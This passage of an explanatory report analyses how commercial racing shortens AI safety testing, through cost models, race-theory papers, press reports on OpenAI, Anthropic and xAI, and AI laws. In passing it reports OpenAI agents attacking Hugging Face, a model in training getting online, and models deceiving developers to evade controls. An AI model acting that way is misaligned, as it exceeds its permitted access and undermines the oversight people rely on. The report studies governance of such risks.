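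The right threshold therefore depends on the response as well as on the danger. Showing a helpline number has almost no downside, so a developer can do it on slight suspicion. A mistaken alert to a parent can do serious damage, and sometimes an accurate one can too. A 15-year-old who has told a chatbot that he is gay and afraid of his father may be in more danger after the alert than before. A police visit can badly frighten someone in distress, and some visits have ended in a death. For the most intrusive responses, *C* can be as irreparable as *H*, and the case for acting early is then much weaker.

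Rules that restrict everyone in advance need the same caution. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) studied how governments could control the chips used to train AI, and warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend the controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Biological weapons meet that standard much more easily than bad advice or insults, which a complaint and a correction can usually remedy.

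## How competition shortens testing

A developer bears the full cost of delaying a release but only part of the harm that testing prevents, so it has a reason to stop testing too early even without rivals. A close rival raises the cost of each week of delay without changing the harm, so the developer stops even earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has finished a model and can test it for *t* weeks before release. All the figures here are invented. The chance that the model causes a serious failure is 10% × e^(−0.3t), which starts at 10% and falls by about a quarter with each week of testing. A failure would do $5 billion of harm, and the firm would bear a fifth of it, or $1 billion. Each week of delay costs the firm $10 million in profit. Its expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

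10t + 100e^(−0.3t)

The firm stops testing when another week would cost as much as it saves. The second term falls at a rate of 30e^(−0.3t) per week, which equals the $10 million weekly cost of delay when t = ln(3) ÷ 0.3, or about 3.7 weeks. If a rival releases a model of similar quality and the cost of delay rises to $25 million a week, the firm stops after ln(1.2) ÷ 0.3 weeks, or about four days. At $30 million a week, it would not test at all.

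A firm that had to count the whole $5 billion would test for much longer.

| | Delay costs $10 million a week | Delay costs $25 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of testing if the firm counts a fifth of the harm | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Chance of failure at release | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Expected harm to everyone | $167 million | $417 million |
| Weeks of testing if the firm counts all the harm | 9.0 | 6.0 |
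| Chance of failure at release | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A testing time of 6.0 weeks is probably too short. Most of the extra $15 million a week goes to the rival, whose customers get a product about as good. A week's delay still costs society roughly $10 million, so the best testing time stays near 9.0 weeks with or without the rival.

The firm stops testing when the remaining chance of failure equals the weekly cost of delay divided by 0.3 times the harm that the firm bears. This threshold does not depend on the starting chance of failure. If the model had started at 20% instead of 10%, the firm would test for 2.3 more weeks and then release it at the same 3.3%.

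The rate of 0.3 assumes that testers find flaws steadily and that the firm repairs each one. Real testing is less steady, since the firm learns almost nothing from a laboratory trial with novices until the trial ends. The rate also depends on the testers' tools. If the firm could test twice as fast, it would stop after 1.5 weeks under the rival's pressure, with a 4.2% chance of failure instead of 8.3%. Without the rival, it would test for 3.0 weeks instead of 3.7 and still release a safer model.

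The firm's one-fifth share of the harm stands for lawsuits, lost customers and the cost of repairs. As in Shavell's analysis of liability, the share depends on whether victims sue and whether the firm can pay. If the share were less than one-fifteenth, the firm would skip testing even without a rival. The firm's share of the harm from a pandemic would be far below that.

The assumption that a firm loses the same amount with each week of delay is also a simplification. It may lose most of its wavering customers in the first two weeks after a rival's launch, and after that it loses little by finishing its tests.

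The firm also tests for less time when it expects to catch failures after release. If it expects monitoring to halve its costs from a failure, it tests for 1.4 weeks instead of 3.7, and the chance of failure at release doubles to 6.7%. Testing less may be sensible if a failure means a wrong refund, but not if it means a death.

### Racing to finish first

In the example the rival's behaviour is fixed, but in a race each firm's haste also affects the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At *e*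 = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

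or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With more teams, each one wins less often and so has less to lose by cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas for e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams can judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close second cuts them to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, but they make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable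 of five teams is rarely weak.

The model describes a race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and only the winner's choice matters. AI companies, by contrast, release several models a year, the second-best model still sells, and any of them can do harm. The result about the number of rivals is probably more robust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms also shifts them towards speed. The result about knowledge depends more on the setup, and a model in which firms can respond to each other reverses it.

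### A disaster that would hit every competitor

One might expect firms to slow down if a disaster would ruin them all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. The paper, which first circulated in 2025, belongs to the theory of real options, which puts a value on being able to wait before an irreversible investment. Two states race to deploy an AI that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the leader takes a prize *V*, and otherwise each state suffers a loss *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

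leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose I is $10 billion, π is 90% and D is $1,000 billion. Leading is better than following if the prize exceeds $11 billion, but the leader expects a loss unless the prize exceeds $122 billion. Between these two values, each state would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D raises its upper end to $233 billion and leaves the lower end unchanged.

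The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a state holds back, its rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster, so restraint achieves nothing. Tan also gives a formula for states that differ in safety, and uses it to show that a state will hurry more if it thinks it is the safer one. The same formula applies when the rival is safer. If the rival would test for longer and reach 95% safety, deploying first adds five percentage points to the risk of losing $1,000 billion. Leading is then better only if the prize exceeds $67 billion, so the size of the disaster does deter a state from deploying first.

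The prize is also split more evenly in the chatbot market. If the follower kept 40% of it, the lower threshold would rise from $11 billion to $56 billion. Tan describes a race in continuous time, but the thresholds come from one comparison at the moment of deployment, as Tan acknowledges, so they can't be used to calculate how long a developer would test.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If one firm pauses, its rival may pause too, since neither wants the disaster. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, while *pacing*, where both firms hold back so that safety research can keep up, is the only stable outcome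 when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable.

Suppose the two firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and by 5% when both pace themselves to the speed of safety research. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the firms together do better by pacing once that risk exceeds 5%, the growth they give up. Even then, pacing may not be stable, because one firm could gain by breaking away. Breaking away is more tempting if a firm can hide its progress, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowledge of rivals therefore makes the race safer here, the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result.

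The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how large the risk is, but real executives disagree, and one who puts the yearly risk at 1% will race against one who puts it at 10%. The model's firms also care only about their own profits, so the prospect of a disaster that killed many people but left both companies in business would not restrain them.

### Prevention that protects other firms

Nagaraj and Lee show that firms can underinvest in prevention even when they aren't racing. In their model, firms that use AI agents are linked, so an attack on one can spread to others. Each firm decides how much to spend on removing its agents' access to dangerous actions. It considers the damage that spreads to other firms and then back to itself, but ignores the damage those other firms suffer.

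If five firms are all linked to one another, and each firm's risk includes a tenth of every other firm's, then by Nagaraj and Lee's formula each firm buys about 64% of the prevention that would be best for the five together. If the links are twice as strong, each buys a third. The shortfall is largest for the firms that could spread the most damage, so Nagaraj and Lee would set stricter requirements for better-connected firms.

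The firms in this theorem don't compete for customers and have no release date to bring forward, so the theorem isn't about speed. Applying it to AI developers requires assuming that one developer's failure endangers the others, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The theorem affects which remedies could work. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so a meeting of chief executives would change nothing, and only a rule or weaker links between firms would help. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, firms might persuade each other to pace themselves and then continue to do so. Which model fits better depends on how much of the risk from its own haste a developer expects to bear.

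### A race played by volunteers

Laboratory evidence on such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of ending it.

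The data did not support the preregistered predictions. Players behaved the same at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis, the researchers found that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being further ahead made players who had chosen Safe less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The lead did not have that effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe. The copying is more reliable, and it matches the worry that companies will use a rival's shortcuts to justify their own. But the setbacks hurt only the players themselves, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their choices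 could harm strangers.

### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one of them said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

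Two of the complaints concerned how the tests were done. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker models. Such testing requires special data and outside experts. Testers also often worked on a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved before training ends, which a former employee called bad practice.

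OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, that no rule required it to test customised versions, and that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Automation can lower the risk even when testing takes less time, as in the worked example. The six months for GPT-4 probably also included working out how to test such a model, which OpenAI did not have to repeat. But automation would have to speed up testing enormously to make up for a cut from six months to a week. Automated tests also work best for known dangers. Windows Central reports a source's claim that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. With better tools, testers might have found them sooner, but probably not within a few days if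 nobody knew what to look for.

A few outside testers have reported that their time was limited. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the American and British safety institutes had a "limited period" of access to test OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote that it evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance out of the model. Neither statement shows that a longer test would have changed the decision to release.

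Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* article carried by DT Next. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no safeguards. OpenAI told the *Times* that it took such concerns seriously and had since slowed some development.

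David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and published his reasons in October 2026. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the week before. Robinson and the two employees had direct knowledge, but they did not specify how many days were cut from any test.

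### Missing and late safety reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company publicly for it. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether a report existed. xAI published one in August, more than a month after the launch.

Other developers have done similar things on a smaller scale. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A company may run tests without publishing a report, so outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether it tested the model. The Vanguard USA cites Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, as saying that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work went unpublished.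 French-Owen also described how a small team built Codex in seven weeks.

### What gives way first

Nobody has published a comparison of a developer's testing plan with the testing it carried out, so the order in which developers weaken or drop safeguards is partly a guess. The table separates inferences from documented facts.

| Safeguard | Why it is vulnerable (inferred) | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
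| Outside testing | Testers need contracts, access and a nearly finished model, so their work falls just before the launch date | The institutes had a "limited period" with o1, and METR had a relatively short time with o3 |
| Repair and retest | It comes last, and each repair makes some earlier results out of date | Testers worked on checkpoints; no company reports how often it skipped a retest |
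| Documentation | Writing a report takes the testers' time and brings in no customers | Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before their reports |
| Monitoring | The firm can add it while the model is already earning money | OpenAI widened its monitoring of models under test only after the Hugging Face attack |

The last row supports the idea that companies postpone monitoring, but it also shows the danger of doing so, because the harm occurred before the models were on sale and before monitoring began.

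### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, GPT-5 sixteen weeks later, GPT-5.1 fourteen weeks after that, and GPT-5.2 four weeks later, on 11 December. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" at the start of December, when Google's Gemini 3 was drawing attention away from ChatGPT, but OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 had been in preparation for months. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November.

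These gaps are much shorter than the eight months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but they did not shrink steadily from 2025 to 2026. They are also a poor measure of testing time, because a company can test one model while it sells another, and an update may need fewer new tests than a model trained from scratch.

Short intervals between releases limit what anyone can learn about a model after release. If a model is replaced after ten weeks, there is hardly time for the months of red-teaming that Clymer and colleagues recommend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the pace of development and release as one reason why there is so little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

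### Deadlines at the drug regulator

The best-measured parallel comes from medicine. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most applications by a set deadline. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

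The odds that a drug was later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the deadline group, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The estimates are rough because few drugs are withdrawn, and the plausible range for the withdrawal odds ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high.

FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal. The researchers corrected errors in their dataset but maintained that the link held, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. These drugs may have been riskier anyway, because difficult applications may take longer to review and so be decided near the deadline. That does not as easily explain why approvals bunch before deadlines, since the bunching began when the deadlines were introduced.

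The FDA has no rivals and does not profit from early approval, so the study is evidence about fixed dates and only indirectly about competition. A company's announced launch date may have a similar effect. Windows Central repeats a report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests.

The Boeing 737 Max is a closer example of the effect of a rival, though it is a single case. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. Boeing left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manual, and 346 people died in two crashes in which that system pushed the nose down.

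### When rivalry rewards care

Competition can also favour the careful firm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that move faster by ignoring precautions but risk being found out, in which case nobody adopts their product. Suppose cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, and two teams divide the market in proportion to their speed. Against a careful rival, the careless team gets 60% of the market instead of half if it isn't found out. Leaving aside the harm from an accident, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one in six.

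Liability works in the same direction, and the worked example suggests it could have a large effect. If the firm bore two-fifths of the harm instead of one-fifth, it would test for 2.9 weeks under the rival's pressure instead of 0.6. Tan reaches a similar conclusion, because a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys first does not cancel out. Tan would make developers pay a deposit and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the suicide region, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still deter to some extent.

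OpenAI's behaviour since July 2026 gives the optimists some support. After the Hugging Face attack became public, the company paused some of its training and cancelled a model. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outside testing, which is easy to cut back before a launch, became more valuable to OpenAI once its reputation had suffered. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow such a race, and a few months of restraint at one company are too little evidence to refute that.

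Customers reward some kinds of safety much more than others. A business will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete its files. The same business gains nothing from a classifier that keeps a stranger from making a virus, and it may complain when the classifier interrupts its work, as Anthropic's customers did.

Skipping tests also harms a developer's reputation only if somebody finds out. Suppose one developer skips its biological tests and as a result has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an epidemic, while its rival tests properly and has almost no chance. After five years, there is about a 95% chance that neither has contributed to one, in which case a customer comparing their records would see no difference.

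## Commitments and laws that set the time before release

A developer that waits alone loses customers to rivals that don't, but a rule that makes every developer wait prevents most of that loss. In the worked example about testing time, a close rival raised the cost of a week's delay from $10 million to $25 million. A firm that tested for nine weeks, the best length for society, would give up $225 million if its rival was selling during that time, but about $90 million if a law made both firms test for nine weeks.

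Requiring every company to wait the same length of time also keeps their releases in the same order. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and another on 15 March, and both must test for nine weeks. They release on 3 May and 17 May, so the faster company keeps its two-week lead. If only the faster company had to wait, it would release its model seven weeks after its rival.

Even without a rival, the firm in the example stopped testing too early, after 3.7 weeks, because it bore only a fifth of the harm. A rule therefore has to set a minimum time or a safety standard, not just assure each firm that the others will hold back. Once a firm has to wait, testing costs it little more than the testers' wages, so even a careless firm has some reason to use the time.

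All this depends on the rule covering every serious rival and someone checking that they follow it. The earliest rules were company policies, which bind only the company that wrote them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards a model at each level would need, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

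Under this pledge, Anthropic could originally take a rival's behaviour into account only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the October 2024 version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the US government to regulate.

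Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with the classifiers that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, which became mandatory for its strongest models in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic's shortfalls in the first year were small. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its testers would not have to rush.

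In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and gave three reasons. First, it had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model parameters from theft, which described its top security standard as "currently not possible".

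The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

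The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The commitments and the recommendations differ most for the most dangerous abilities. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even a well-funded team could get past the safeguards or steal the model.

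Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, independent of particular releases. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the decision.

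Two remaining commitments depend on competitors' models and safeguards. The clearer one applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other commitment applies when competitors have strong safeguards, and aims to keep Anthropic in line with its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that competitors are following them.

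The commitment for a leading company is sensible, because a company with a four-month lead can spend much of that time on safety without falling behind. But it requires nothing in a close race, where the pressure to skip tests is greatest. It also depends on clear evidence about models that competitors keep secret.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. That freedom is worth less than the old pledge, because a rival that might also be willing to wait can't rely on it.

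In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, before it reached the levels whose safeguards it thought it could not build alone. A pledge that a company expects to break also misleads regulators who might otherwise act. But the pledge to pause mattered mainly when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic no longer promises to act alone in those situations.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

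OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. If a model reaches the "High" level in biology or hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. One condition for including a danger in the framework is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", the kind that detection does little to reduce.

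The framework's section on marginal risk lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor did and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they let the least careful one lower the standard for the others. If four companies had the same clause and a fifth released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, the four could weaken their own safeguards to just above that level. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

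On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work with the model continue. Whether this counts as the halt that the framework called for depends on whether those requirements were the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI didn't say that they were.

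On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. GPT-6 Astra's system card is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The pause mostly affected training, so it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI tested the finished model.

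A longer pause followed the incident on 20 September in which a model in training got online. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Both pauses were corrective responses to danger that had already appeared, but they were also preventive against whatever the models might have done next.

OpenAI has changed the 2025 framework in practice. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now considers the original 2023 version out of date for systems that can hack on their own. In August, it promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing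 any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration because AI models change too unpredictably for the kind of argument engineers make about aircraft.

In the November account, OpenAI's process includes safety cases and reviews between research, staff use and public release. OpenAI acknowledged that these steps slow its releases, according to IT Home. The new checks start earlier than a release gate, which makes sense after a year in which models did damage before anyone could buy them. However, OpenAI still decides how strong a safety case must be, and a rival that skips these steps saves the time OpenAI spends on them.

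OpenAI has made this complaint itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports the company's statement that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require a company to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability level. Companies that took more precautions would no longer be at a disadvantage.

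### The delays Amodei announced

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal a few hours earlier, on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a requirement to pace progress at the frontier. The testing rules would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

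Amodei described three separate waits, which are easy to confuse.

| Wait | Length | What it delays | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Anthropic's internal speed limit | 14 days | Use of a new frontier model in research on future models; safety work is exempt | Anthropic, by its own choice |
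| Proposed legal speed limit | 60 to 90 days | The same kind of use | Every frontier developer, if Congress agrees |

None of these waits directly sets the time between finishing a model and selling it. Under the proposed limit, a company could sell a model on the first day and would only have to keep it out of its own research for two or three months. The limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next one faster. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build its successor, and this study might also reveal dangers to customers.

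Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% that day, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what waiting costs a company, especially because the shares had just fallen below their launch price. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, and notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

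Citing Reuters, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) notes that the 14-day wait Anthropic chose for itself is much shorter than the one it wants for everyone. This gap need not be hypocrisy, because the argument about competition implies that a company will accept a long wait if it also binds its rivals, but only a short one if it doesn't. The gap is also a rough measure of how much a company thinks it would lose by waiting alone.

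Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, argued that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to do so. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain that last belief or say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

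### Duties under European and American law

Three laws now set duties for the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not the duties for general-purpose models.

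California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

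| | Before release | After release or after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. Evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect it from theft. Under the code, release it only if the company judges the risks acceptable, and give the EU's AI Office a report by the release date, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. | Report serious incidents without undue delay. The code's deadlines for a first report are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. |
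| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, publish a report that includes, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them. | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. |
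| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework similar to California's, and publish information about new models. | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. |

No law in the table sets a minimum testing time. A company could meet California's duties before release with one week of tests, as long as it described them accurately and its published framework allowed it. New York's original bill prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition. The EU's code comes closest to making release depend on acceptable risk, but each company sets and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code, though the Act still binds it.

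The laws do reduce the competitive disadvantage of some safety measures. Publishing a safety report no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage, because its competitors must publish one too. Grok 4's missing system card in July 2025 would now be a problem under California law as well as for the developer's reputation. The legal duties don't weaken when a rival releases a dangerous system, whereas OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements in that case.

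SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law. Mowshowitz cites it as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that this framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. OpenAI's equivalent document covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law requires.

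The incident rules are detective safeguards in the strict sense. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require an injury, a death or other harm to have already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the four covers a jailbreak that a company finds before anyone uses it for harm, although a warning would help rivals most at that point. The 15-day reporting deadline is reasonable for an authority collecting statistics but far too long for one trying to stop an attack.

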